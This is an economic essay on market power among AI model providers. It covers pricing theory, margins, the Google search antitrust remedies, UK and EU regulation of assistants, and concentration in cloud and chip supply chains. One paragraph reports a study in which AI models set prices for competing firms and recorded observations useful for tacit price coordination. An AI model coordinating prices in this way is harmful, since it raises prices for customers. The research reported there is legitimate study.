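More rivals don't always mean less monopoly power. A provider can lose share because rivals win newcomers, even while it keeps its own customers, as ChatGPT's steady traffic shows. If those customers can't easily switch, the provider can still raise their prices. They would be safer if it had to charge everyone the same, because a price rise would then put off newcomers too. Published API prices work this way, but in negotiated contracts a provider can offer a discount to a company that is still choosing and refuse one to a company that can't easily leave.

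Kahn is right that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, but a rival needs spare computing capacity to serve them. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's amended prospectus, which lists $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments that cost "significantly more" than its multi-year ones. If the provider with the most revenue has to pay extra for capacity at short notice, a smaller one would struggle to take on hundreds of its largest customers at once.

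### How much a second or third rival is worth

The third step depends on how providers compete. In 1838 the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed firms that each choose how much to sell and accept whatever price the market then sets. A firm that sells more pushes the price down, including the price of everything it was already selling, so a firm with a large share has more reason to hold back. Its most profitable choice satisfies:

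(P − c) / P = s / ε

Here P is the price, c is the cost of serving one more unit, s is the firm's share, and ε is the elasticity of total demand, written without its minus sign. The left side is the firm's margin. Averaging it over all firms, with each weighted by its share, gives a formula that uses the concentration index:

average margin = (HHI / 10,000) / ε

With an elasticity of 2 and a cost of $2 per million tokens, the results are:

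| Equal firms | HHI | Average margin | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 50% | $4.00 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 25% | $2.67 |
| 3 | 3,333 | 16.7% | $2.40 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 10% | $2.22 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 5% | $2.11 |

The second firm lowers the price by $1.33 and the third by another 27 cents. The fourth through tenth together lower it by only another 29 cents.

Under the same formula, the fall in the AI index for web visits from 6,040 to 3,970 would lower the average margin from 30% to 20%. The index for API spending rose from about 2,800 to 4,067 between Menlo's 2025 and 2026 estimates, which would raise the margin from 14% to 20%. These are rough illustrations, since most assistant users pay nothing and nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity. At an elasticity of 1, the 2026 API margin would be 41%.

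Another French mathematician, Joseph Bertrand, objected in 1883 that firms usually set prices. If two providers sell identical models that each cost $2 to serve, and one charges $4, the other can charge $3.90 and take every customer. They undercut each other until the price reaches $2. In this case, adding more providers doesn't lower the price any further.

When costs differ, the second-cheapest provider limits what the cheapest can charge, so customers are protected by having one rival nearly as good as the leader. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) designs a platform that sends users' questions to competing providers, and proves that nearly all the questions go to the cheapest provider that meets the required quality. That provider's average profit per question approaches the gap between its own cost and the next-lowest. If three qualified providers have costs of $2, $3 and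 $5 per question, the winner earns about $1, and would earn the same if the $5 provider closed.

Real customers don't treat models as identical. Du collected prices for 318 models in March 2026, which ranged from $0.01 to $150 per million input tokens. Bertrand's result also can't last where development is expensive, because a price equal to the cost of serving customers leaves no money to pay for the next model. Unless the products differ enough to support a margin, some providers leave.

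Capacity decides which of the two theories fits better. In 1983 the economists David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed that firms which first choose their capacity and then compete on price can end up with Cournot's prices. AI providers make a similar early commitment. Anthropic, for example, typically contracts for computing 12 to 18 months ahead, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026). When computing is scarce, a provider gains little by cutting prices because it can't serve many more customers. If providers order too much capacity, each has an incentive to fill it at almost any price. The same three firms could therefore earn high margins in a shortage and almost none in a glut.

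Less monopoly power also means less profit to tax. If the monopolist in the table sells a billion units and makes $2 billion, three equal firms would sell 2.8 billion units and make $1.1 billion between them. Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, finds the same tension in a model of the whole economy, where opening concentrated AI markets may be fairer but can shrink the profits available for public transfers. He doesn't treat this as a reason to recommend monopoly. Tax revenue also depends heavily on the share of profit that governments collect. In the example, a third of the three firms' profit is more than 15% of the monopolist's.

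### When a large share is harmless

William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig argued in 1982 that even a monopolist may have no power over prices if its market is contestable. A market is contestable if an outsider can enter with the same costs, undercut the monopolist and leave without losing its investment. The monopolist then cannot charge more than its average cost, because any extra profit would attract an entrant.

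Their standard example was airlines, because a plane can easily move to another route. But after the United States deregulated fares, economists found that routes with fewer airlines tended to have higher prices. The threat of entry lowered prices less than an airline actually flying the route did. An incumbent can cut its fares within hours, so an entrant can't count on getting today's high price.

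Hosting open-weight models comes close to the ideal of entry that costs nothing to undo, because a new host needs little more than chips. At the frontier, a newcomer has to sink billions of dollars into research and computing before it has anything to sell, and the incumbents can cut their prices on the day it launches. The Fortune journalist Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion of computing contracts in Anthropic's prospectus, 70% of which the company can't cancel. Commitments like these make entry expensive to undo.

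One rival's entry did bring down a high price quickly. In late 2024 OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that works through a problem before it answers, cost $15 per million input tokens, about 19 times as much as ordinary models in Du's data. DeepSeek then released R1 at $0.55. Du concludes that the premium came from market power, since no firm could profitably charge $0.55 if reasoning were inherently expensive. This conclusion assumes that DeepSeek was making a profit at that price and that OpenAI could have matched its costs. The effect was brief. In the next quarter, a newer OpenAI model replaced o1 at the top, and the price in Du's series was $10, or 23 times that of ordinary models.

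### Prices in 2026

In May 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Flexes Pricing Power as Its Customers Willingly Eat the Cost* described a provider that charged more and kept its business customers. In early June, Axios reported that American companies were entering a "sticker shock phase", citing a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain in which 40% said that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. OpenAI and Anthropic both cut prices in late summer.

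The average price Ramp's customers pay for a million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September. Ramp found that providers were cutting prices and customers were moving to cheaper models, both of which lower the average. Frontier models' share of tokens has fallen from 53% to 45% since August, but even if standard models were free, that shift would lower the average price by only 15%, so it can't explain most of the decline. Similar shifts between March and August may have contributed.

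Anthropic's accounts suggest that its own price cuts were much smaller than 41%. The cuts reduced its third-quarter revenue by $600 million, about 3% of what it would otherwise have been. The 41% and 3% figures cover different periods, but they are consistent with customers saving money largely by choosing cheaper models. This still puts competitive pressure on providers, because a provider can't raise the price of its best model very far if its customers decide they don't need it.

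Du finds a similar division over a longer period. Prices fell by about 47% a year for cheap models and 36% for mid-priced ones, but showed almost no trend for flagship models. The trend lines fit the data loosely, and the flagship result comes partly from Du's definition of a flagship as a model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens. A top model whose price falls below $5 therefore drops out of the group instead of lowering its average.

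A falling price doesn't by itself show that market power is shrinking. If a provider's cost falls from $2 to $0.50 and its price from $4 to $2, customers pay half as much, but the provider's margin rises from 50% to 75%. Costs have fallen fast in this industry, so a test of market power needs to include margins as well as prices.

### What the margins show

OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue it keeps after the cost of serving its customers, was 39% early in 2026. Before Anthropic published its accounts, the research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic's margin was about 44% for the second quarter. Both are about twice the 20% margin that Cournot's formula gives for API spending if the elasticity of demand is 2, and close to the margin it gives if the elasticity is 1.

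*Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, by Palazzolo, has a much higher figure in its headline, but that can't be the margin after all computing costs. Anthropic took in $2.08 for every dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter, according to Tully, so computing alone took 48 cents of each dollar of revenue. An 85% margin leaves only 15 cents for costs, so it must exclude most of the computing or cover only part of the business.

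Anthropic's ratio of revenue to computing costs was below 0.7 at the end of 2025, then rose before falling back to 1.72 in the third quarter of 2026. Sacra warns that the ratio isn't a gross margin, because computing costs include work other than answering customers, such as training. The ratio also varies with how well the company plans its capacity. Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic to an airline that pays for its planes whether or not the seats are full. In the second quarter, computing costs rose 64% while revenue rose 144%, and Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million. In the third quarter, computing costs rose 77% while revenue rose 47%, and the company lost $567 million. About half of that quarter's computing costs were for expensive short-term capacity. A donation scheme that involved no cash added another $2.0 billion of costs.

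Rivals' prices explain little of this swing, so a single quarter's margin is poor evidence of market power. A better measure would compare the price of a token with the cost of producing it. Strauss and O'Reilly note that Anthropic's filing omits both figures, as well as token volumes, and they want the US Securities and Exchange Commission to require all three. Oil companies already have to report the average price and production cost of a barrel.

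A company can have a healthy gross margin and still lose a lot of money. OpenAI had an operating loss of $9.3 billion in the first quarter, mostly because of research, according to 龙. Providers need a margin to pay for development, so the 39% gross margin doesn't show monopoly profits. Anthropic comes closer to earning them. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and the donation charges, was 19% in the second quarter and 15% in the third, according to Nolan.

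### Three firms instead of one

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude had 93% of visits to the seven assistants in October 2026. In February 2025 the top three, which then included DeepSeek instead of Claude, had 94%. ChatGPT's decline made a monopoly less likely, but it barely changed the chance of an oligopoly, in which a few firms control the market. In Menlo's data, the top three providers' share of API spending rose from 88% to 95% in a year. Du's paper accurately describes both a sharp fall in concentration and a "tight oligopoly" in early 2026, when the top four providers held an 81% share.

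Under Cournot's assumptions, an oligopoly of three is still a large improvement over a monopoly, since its margin is a third of a monopolist's. Under Bertrand's, three firms and thirty produce the same margin. The number of firms matters most when they can avoid competing hard with one another.

It also matters which firm gains share. Google already dominates search, and many people now ask an assistant questions they would once have typed into a search engine. Suppose 100 such questions divide into 70 for Google search, 5 for Gemini, 20 for ChatGPT and 5 for one other assistant. If Gemini then takes 5 questions from ChatGPT, the concentration index falls from 5,000 to 3,890 among assistants alone, but it rises from 6,050 to 6,650 across all 100 questions because Google's share grows from 75% to 80%. This concern is weaker if Gemini's new questions come from Google's own search engine, because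 Google's total stays the same. Without Gemini, Google might also have lost much of its search business to ChatGPT, which would have replaced one dominant firm with another.

Current prices may also be too low to last. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI was still "far off from profitability" in the third quarter of 2026. If investors stop funding providers' losses, weaker providers could close and the rest could raise prices.

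The survivors could raise prices only so far before customers switched to alternatives. Suppose a provider wants to recover $40 billion in losses over five years and sells 6 quadrillion tokens a year. It would have to charge $1.33 more per million tokens than it otherwise would. Customers who can use an open model that is a few months older would leave, so those who need the best model would pay the increase. A provider whose losses come mainly from research, as OpenAI's do, could also survive without raising prices if it could cut its research budget without falling behind.

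Too much capacity could push prices down. Rijo puts Anthropic's spending commitments, nearly all of them for computing and infrastructure, at $895.4 billion over the next two decades. OpenAI had promised cloud companies about $665 billion through 2030. If demand is lower than expected, both will have to pay for computers whether or not they use them, so selling tokens cheaply will be better than selling none. Customers would benefit at first, but a price war like this is a common way for an industry to lose its weaker firms.

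Frequent changes of leader don't necessarily protect customers either. Suppose a different provider releases the best model every four months and charges $10 per million tokens until a rival matches it, after which the price falls to $3. A customer who always needs the best model pays $10 all year, while one who can wait four months always pays $3. Du's figures for reasoning models look much like this. The high price disappeared when DeepSeek caught up, and a high price returned with the next model.

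The economist Joseph Schumpeter defended temporary monopolies of this sort in the 1940s because their profits fund the inventions that end them. A temporary monopolist also has little room to let its product get worse. Mowshowitz attributes part of Anthropic's weaker third quarter to a period when users disliked several of its Opus models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic's revenue still grew 47%, so its growth slowed but customers did not leave in large numbers.

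### Keeping prices high without an agreement

Oligopolists can sometimes charge monopoly prices without ever speaking to one another. If each expects the others to match any price cut, nobody gains by cutting first. Economists call this tacit coordination, and a simple model gives the conditions for it. Suppose n equal firms charge the monopoly price and share a profit of π in each period. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole π once, but starts a price war that leaves everyone with nothing afterwards. Staying in line is worth at least as much as cheating if:

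δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Here δ is what a dollar of the next period's profit is worth today. For firms to sustain coordination, δ has to be at least 0.5 with two firms, 0.67 with three and 0.9 with ten. At ordinary interest rates, a dollar of next month's profit is worth about 99 cents today, so even ten patient firms could coordinate in theory.

However, δ also includes the chance that a firm will still be competitive in the next period. If a provider thinks there is only a 60% chance that its model will still be among the best next quarter, δ is about 0.6. Two such firms could sustain high prices, but three could not, because each would gain more by cutting its price to win customers while it can. Fast progress therefore helps keep an oligopoly competitive.

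Negotiated discounts also make it harder for providers to coordinate on higher prices. List prices for tokens are public, so rivals see a cut at once, but they can't easily match a private discount to a bank. Hosts of open models also have no reason to go along with higher prices. OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices in the summer of 2026, which is the opposite of what successful coordination would produce, although firms that fail to coordinate one year may learn to do it later.

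AI models may make such learning easier for the companies that use them. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), researchers made models from four providers the pricing managers of four competing firms. Each model was told to maximise its firm's long-run profit, and in every round it saw its own notes and everyone's prices from the last 20 rounds. A sample note in the paper records that prices have been stable and that "small moves are not followed", which is useful for a firm to know before it tries to lead prices upward. The setting favours coordination because there are only four firms and the price records are complete. The study tests models that set prices for other companies, so it has no direct bearing on what OpenAI or Anthropic charge for tokens.

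Providers could coordinate their own prices more easily if progress slowed. Customers would have less reason to switch, each provider could count on still being in the market next year, and δ would rise towards the level three firms need to sustain coordination, even if no provider left.

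## How courts and competition authorities weigh AI rivalry

Judges and regulators have to decide what large companies may do with their phones, browsers and messaging apps before they know whether a few AI providers will keep competing hard. They have drawn two opposite lessons from the rise of AI assistants. One is that rivalry is working, so officials should intervene less. The other is that it is new and fragile, so officials should protect rivals' access to customers before they lose it. Both lessons appear in the ruling on Google's search engine.

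### Google's search monopoly

In August 2024, the American judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly. His ruling covered two US markets, general search services and the text adverts shown with search results. Google paid more than $26 billion for default placement in 2021, under contracts that shut out other search engines. Its share of American searches rose from 80% in 2009 to 89.2% in 2020, and half of all searches went through defaults covered by those contracts.

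On September 2, 2025, Mehta set out the remedies against Google in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). No witness at the first trial had called AI a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing did. The Justice Department and the plaintiff states wanted measures to stop Google from dominating AI assistants as it had dominated search. Google answered that competition in AI was already intense and that restrictions would handicap the company.

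Mehta largely accepted Google's description, calling generative AI "highly competitive" and citing newcomers such as Grok and DeepSeek, plentiful capital, and models that kept overtaking one another. Witnesses from Google and OpenAI, which both stood to benefit if he believed this, had told him the same.

The market shares Mehta cited look much less competitive. OpenAI calculated that in December 2024 ChatGPT had about 85% of the US market, Gemini 7% and Claude 3%. Those three shares alone give a concentration index of about 7,280, four times the 1,800 threshold. Google estimated that in March 2025 ChatGPT received 1.2 billion of the roughly 1.7 billion daily queries across six assistants, or 71%. Mehta evidently judged the market by how easily companies entered and caught up rather than by how evenly they shared it. ChatGPT has since lost share, but he did not have that evidence when he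 ruled.

In the Google search case, Judge Amit Mehta had to decide whether the remedies could cover AI assistants. He did not define a market for assistants, because nobody had accused Google of monopolising one. Instead he used a test from the 2002 Microsoft case, which asks whether a new technology can do the same job as the monopolist's product and has a reasonable chance of weakening the monopoly. He found that assistants met the test, since people use them to look up many of the same things they search for on Google. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of AI.

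Other evidence suggested that assistants were not yet replacing search engines. Google's US searches rose by 1.5% to 2% after it introduced AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on its results page. People also rarely used assistants to shop or to find a particular website, and the latter accounts for nearly 12% of Google searches.

### How AI affected the remedies

The Justice Department wanted Google to sell Chrome, whose default setting accounts for about 20% of American searches, but Judge Mehta refused to order the sale. *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, links that outcome to AI, but the judge's reasons for letting Google keep Chrome did not include competition from AI assistants.

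The judge declined to order Google to sell Chrome mainly because American law requires a clearer link between illegal conduct and dominance before a court breaks up a company, and Google also owed its position to a better search engine. The illegal contracts didn't involve its ownership of Chrome. More than 80% of Chrome's users live outside the United States, while the case concerned only American markets. Chrome also depends on Google's systems for security, storage and sign-in, so a sale could have made the browser worse. The government's economist expected a sale to move only about 7% of searches to rivals.

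AI mattered much more to another of Mehta's refusals, when he declined to ban Google from paying for default placement. The government's economist thought a ban could shift 31% of searches, but Mehta found that estimate too speculative and worried about the side effects. Phone makers would lose income, and Mozilla said the loss could put its Firefox browser out of business. Many companies would also keep Google as the default without payment, which would save Google billions. He added that AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft. Their money gave him hope that Google wouldn't simply outbid them.

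That hope is reasonable for the richest AI companies. Suppose Google earns $30 from every thousand searches and a newcomer earns $20. To match Google's highest bid for a default that brings 100 billion searches a year, the newcomer would have to lose $1 billion a year. OpenAI has raised enough money to afford that for a while, but a small company could not. Mehta conceded that the payments might weaken his other remedies, and said he would reconsider banning them if competition did not recover.

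He was less willing to trust the market with Gemini. His order stops Google from:

- making a licence for its Play Store or any other app depend on a phone maker installing or promoting Gemini
- making payments for one Google app depend on the placement of another
- making a share of its revenue depend on a partner keeping Gemini for more than a year
- forbidding a partner to offer a rival assistant, search engine or browser

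Google had proposed much of this itself, and weeks before the hearing it had waived contract terms that limited how three Android partners could promote rival assistants. Mehta made the limits stricter by applying the one-year limit to phone makers and carriers as well as browser developers, ruling out exclusive Gemini deals with Apple, and asking for wording that would cover assistants Google hasn't launched yet.

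Google can still pay Samsung to feature Gemini prominently, but it can't stop Samsung from putting ChatGPT beside it, or withhold the Play Store if Samsung leaves Gemini out.

Mehta also let AI companies apply for some of the help he ordered for rival search engines, including parts of Google's search index, data on how people use its results, and search results supplied on commercial terms. AI assistants need good search results for grounding, which means writing answers from web pages they look up. OpenAI had asked Google for a partnership to get such results, but Google declined. To qualify, a company must meet security standards and show that it plans to compete in or with search.

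In the Google search case, Judge Amit Mehta refused to make Google report its investments in AI companies because they had nothing to do with the illegal contracts. Yet his list of competitors includes Anthropic, in which Google has invested. The FTC has also studied partnerships of this kind.

### The appeals

Mehta entered the final judgment on December 5, 2025. Google filed a notice of appeal on January 16, 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search*, 2026), and the Justice Department and a group of states filed theirs on February 3.

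The limits on Gemini contracts have stayed in place. Google asked the judge to pause only the duties to share data and supply search results, according to PYMNTS. *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing Duties* (Perlman, 2026) reports that he refused in May but said Google could ask again once a competitor was lined up for access. That suggests no rival was receiving the data eight months after the ruling. Google and the government have since argued over how to carry out the order, and Google has complained that the government's demands go beyond it (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

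Google wants the appeals court to throw out the monopoly finding, which would remove the basis for every remedy. It also objects to including AI products in the remedies. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed on October 21, defends their inclusion and challenges the refusal to ban payments. No heading in the government's cross-appeal concerns Chrome, though the advocacy group Public Knowledge still argues for a sale, according to MediaPost's *Google Should Be Forced To Shed Chrome, Advocacy Group Argues* (2026).

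The appeals court will therefore review Mehta's use of AI rivalry both as a reason not to ban Google's payments for default status and as a reason to extend protection to new companies. The states say that without a ban Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Both sides asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, but the court had not set a date when the government filed its October brief.

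### Gemini in the United Kingdom

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed foundation models, the general-purpose models underneath assistants and other AI products. It warned in 2023 and 2024 that a few large technology companies could use their control of inputs and of routes to customers to shape the market. The reviews produced principles for the industry but no orders.

The CMA's powers over Google come from a separate 2024 law, which lets it give a company "strategic market status". To qualify, a company must have substantial and entrenched market power, and a position of strategic significance, in a particular digital activity, according to the law firm Macfarlanes' *Key takeaways from the CMA's first round of SMS designations*. The CMA defined the activity as general search services, including search advertising, and found that Google handles more than 90% of UK searches.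 It designated Google on October 10, 2025 (CMA, *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services*, 2025).

Tobitt (2025) reported in *Google search, AI Overviews, AI Mode and Discover designated for UK regulation* that the designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search. It excludes the Gemini assistant, though the CMA promised to keep that under review. A UK user's question about which boiler to buy is therefore covered if they ask it in AI Mode but not if they ask it in the Gemini app.

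The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre in Washington, had objected during the consultation to treating Gemini as if it were an ordinary user of Google's search engine (*KGI Comments on SMS Investigation into Google's General Search Services* (2025)). Evidence from the American case supports the objection to some extent, because Mehta found that Gemini draws on parts of Google's search system that outside customers can't buy, including its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things.

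Designation imposes no specific duties by itself. The authority proposed conduct requirements early in 2026 and discussed each with businesses and civil society groups in February, according to the CMA's *Google's general search and search advertising services*.

### WhatsApp and the iPhone

Italian and EU officials thought rivalry was fragile and needed protecting. In October 2025 Meta announced terms that would stop companies from offering general-purpose assistants through WhatsApp's business tools, while Meta AI stayed in the app. Under the terms, a shop could still use AI to answer its customers, but OpenAI could no longer offer ChatGPT as a WhatsApp contact.

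Italy's competition authority was already investigating how Meta had built its assistant into WhatsApp. In December 2025 it ordered Meta to temporarily suspend the new terms, because waiting for a full decision could seriously and irreparably harm competition among assistants. The European Commission opened its own case that month for the rest of the European Economic Area, and in February 2026 it told Meta that it also intended to impose interim measures.

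Both authorities separated the market where Meta was strong, consumer messaging apps, from the market they wanted to protect, AI assistants. The case rested on WhatsApp's position in messaging, so it didn't depend on Meta AI having a large share of assistant use. This approach lets officials act before one company dominates the assistant market, but they have to rely on a prediction. Rivals could still reach people through their own apps and websites, where ChatGPT was far ahead of Meta AI.

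In August 2025, Elon Musk's companies X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Texas over Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into the iPhone's software. They alleged that Apple had about 65% of the American smartphone market and OpenAI at least 80% of the market for generative AI chatbots. They said the arrangement kept Grok and other assistants from the users and data they needed to improve, and accused Apple of favouring ChatGPT in its App Store. The judge refused to dismiss the suit that autumn, which meant only that the claims could go forward.

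Mehta had listed the same deal between Apple and OpenAI as a sign that Google's rivals could get distribution. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a default on the iPhone helps OpenAI compete with Google but makes it harder for xAI to compete with OpenAI. Whether the deal promotes competition therefore depends on which company's dominance concerns the court.

### Choosing between the two inferences

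Sandeep Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government against Google. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) complains that two judges have found that Google broke the law but left it with the means to do so again. The second, Leonie Brinkema, declined in September 2026 to break up Google's advertising technology business. Reason Foundation draws the opposite lesson, that AI disrupted Google's core business while the court was still considering remedies.

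Much of the disagreement is about whether it would be worse to wrongly allow default deals or to wrongly ban payments. Allowing the deals could freeze the market for assistants, the way Mehta said search was frozen for more than a decade, while a ban could cause Firefox to disappear within a few years. Limiting exclusive contracts would do less harm if it proved unnecessary. Google offered most of those limits itself and didn't ask to pause them.

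The market for AI assistants is also less likely than search was to settle around one dominant provider. Every extra search helped Google improve its results, especially for rare questions, while user data seems to give leading assistants a much weaker advantage. The remaining danger is that Google and Apple have more influence than their rivals over which assistants are put in front of users.

Changes in web visits since the ruling offer some support to each side. Gemini, which belongs to the company with the search monopoly, gained the most share in the year to October 2026, as the Justice Department had feared. But Claude gained nearly as much without a phone, browser or search engine of its own. Perplexity lost most of its small share, even though Motorola had agreed to install its app on new phones. The agreement kept Perplexity off the home screen and gave it no spoken wake-up phrase,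 so its decline is weak evidence about the effect of a true default.

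## Shared suppliers, investors and errors behind rival models

Judge Mehta counted Anthropic among Google's competitors, but Google owns part of Anthropic, rents it computers and sells its models. Ties like these can limit how much adding providers spreads the risk, because providers that share a supplier or make the same mistakes can still fail together.

### The suppliers behind every provider

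Akimitsu calculated the HHI for each step in the chain that supplies AI models, and most of the highest scores are far upstream.

| Step | Leading share | HHI | Effective number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of models (on OpenRouter) | 19% for the largest provider | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% for the top three | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% for the top three | 2,030 | 4.9 |
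| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% for the largest maker | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% for TSMC | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% for ASML | about 10,000 | 1 |

Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. The Taiwanese company TSMC does most of the advanced packaging, which joins the memory and the processor into one working unit. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the kind of lithography machine needed to print the circuits of the most advanced chips.

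A provider can change its chip designer and still depend on the same suppliers. Anthropic rents Nvidia chips and has agreed to about $161 billion of leases for systems built on Google's own chips, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Using both gives it some protection if Nvidia raises prices, but both kinds of chip need high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC usually packages both.

A company that is the only supplier of an input has power over everyone who needs it. If TSMC can package 10 million chips a year and its customers want 15 million, its choice of who waits affects which AI providers can grow. Economists call it foreclosure when a supplier deliberately shuts out some customers this way.

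The supplier can also raise prices, and competition among AI providers removes only part of the increase. Suppose buyers would take 10 billion units of AI output if it were free, and 1 billion fewer for each dollar added to the price. Each unit needs an input that costs $2 to make, and providers have no other costs. If input suppliers compete and AI providers compete, buyers pay $2. If one company controls the input, it earns the most by charging $6, and competing providers pass that price on. If there is also only one AI provider, it adds its own markup and buyers pay $8. The economist Joseph Spengler described this double markup in 1950. Competition among providers therefore saves buyers $2 per unit, but they still pay $4 more than they would if input suppliers also competed.

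An input's price matters less when it makes up a tiny part of a product's cost. If an input accounts for a share θ of the cost, a 1% rise in its price raises the cost by θ%. Suppose an AI chip costs $10,000 to make and contains $1 of gallium, a metal used in chipmaking. A tenfold rise in the price of gallium would add $9, less than a tenth of a percent. But without gallium, the factory can't make the chip. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium. It required export licences for the metal in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply.

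Akimitsu concludes that the main danger with such minerals is losing the supply. Antitrust authorities can do little about it because the suppliers are abroad or under state control. More factories elsewhere would help, since the concentration comes mostly from where companies built refineries. China, for example, has 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79% of the world's cobalt. New mines and refineries take years to build, though, and an established producer can undercut them.

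The cloud score uses revenue in place of computing capacity, and the model score covers only OpenRouter's unusual customers on a single day. Using Menlo Ventures' 2026 estimates of API spending, models score 4,067, almost the same as memory. Packaging and lithography are much more concentrated than models on either model score. Lithography's score of 10,000 means that ASML has no substitute, but it doesn't measure how likely ASML's machines are to become unavailable.

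### Cloud companies that rent, resell and invest

Anthropic depends on three cloud companies that also compete with it. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reported in October that the company's first filing disclosed commitments to spend at least $269 billion with the three. The minimum rose to $276.2 billion in the amended filing of November 2, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

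| Cloud company | Anthropic's minimum spending | Contract ends | Investment in Anthropic | Rival models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | July 2033 | 13.4% stake | Gemini |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | April 2036 | 14.6% stake | Nova |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | June 2033 | $5 billion in 2025, more in 2026 | Copilot, and a stake in OpenAI |

Anthropic owes these amounts even if it doesn't use the computers, so it would pay twice if it moved its work to another cloud. It can cancel the contracts only if the cloud company seriously breaches them, or if Microsoft fails to deliver part of the capacity.

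The same three companies also sell Claude to their own customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that their marketplaces brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 44% in the first nine months of 2026. The companies also see Anthropic's prices and contract terms through these marketplaces. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could use what they learn to improve their own products, or give scarce computing capacity to other AI companies they have invested in.

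*Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) is the source for the stakes in the table, which are those after Anthropic's stock-market listing on November 19. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if they all became shares, but a cap in its contract currently prevents that. Amazon's and Google's shares carry no votes, and Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the voting power on most matters, so the two companies' influence comes mainly from their contracts. Nvidia, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC also bought shares alongside the listing, so some of Anthropic's chip suppliers are now among its owners.

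Microsoft has an even larger stake in OpenAI, about 27% after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, then worth about $135 billion, according to 金融界's *据报微软持有OpenAI约27%股份 投资时估值约1350亿美元* (2026). IT之家's *微软Anthropic投资录得32亿美元收益，而OpenAI减记6亿美元* (2026) still gave the figure as 27% in July, though the money OpenAI raised early in 2026 may have reduced it. Bishop's *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026) reports that OpenAI also brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 30, about 11% of Microsoft's total.

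Microsoft owns part of both leading providers, which protects it if one beats the other. From April to June 2026, it gained $3.2 billion on Anthropic and wrote down its OpenAI investment by about $600 million. A customer who pays both providers doesn't get the same protection, because a serious failure in Microsoft's cloud could interrupt both services.

Anthropic rents computers from a company that makes a rival model. According to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026), it agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on Nvidia-based computing from SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. The cost will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers all the capacity, compared with an average of $3.3 billion a month for all of Anthropic's computing in the third quarter. From early 2027 either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. SpaceXAI could then take away a large part of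 a competitor's capacity in three months, though losing about $37 billion a year would be a strong reason not to.

Financial trouble could also spread through these ties. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon make up about 19% of the $578 billion in unfilled orders that Amazon's cloud business had in September. If Anthropic couldn't pay, Amazon would lose some of those orders, and its shares in Anthropic, worth $161 billion at the listing price, would lose value at the same time. Google has promised Anthropic up to $20 billion of further financing but can delay part of it if Anthropic misses its revenue targets.

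This isn't an immediate danger, because before the listing Anthropic had $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, about twice what it owed over the following year. But it expects $451.6 billion of its commitments to fall due before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That averages about $106 billion a year, more than its run-rate revenue of $81 billion in October, so it has to keep growing to pay for its computers.

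### The Federal Trade Commission's study

*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, an FTC staff study from January 2025, examined early versions of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Staff found that the cloud companies had received shares or rights to revenue, along with rights to consultation, control or exclusivity. The AI developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services.

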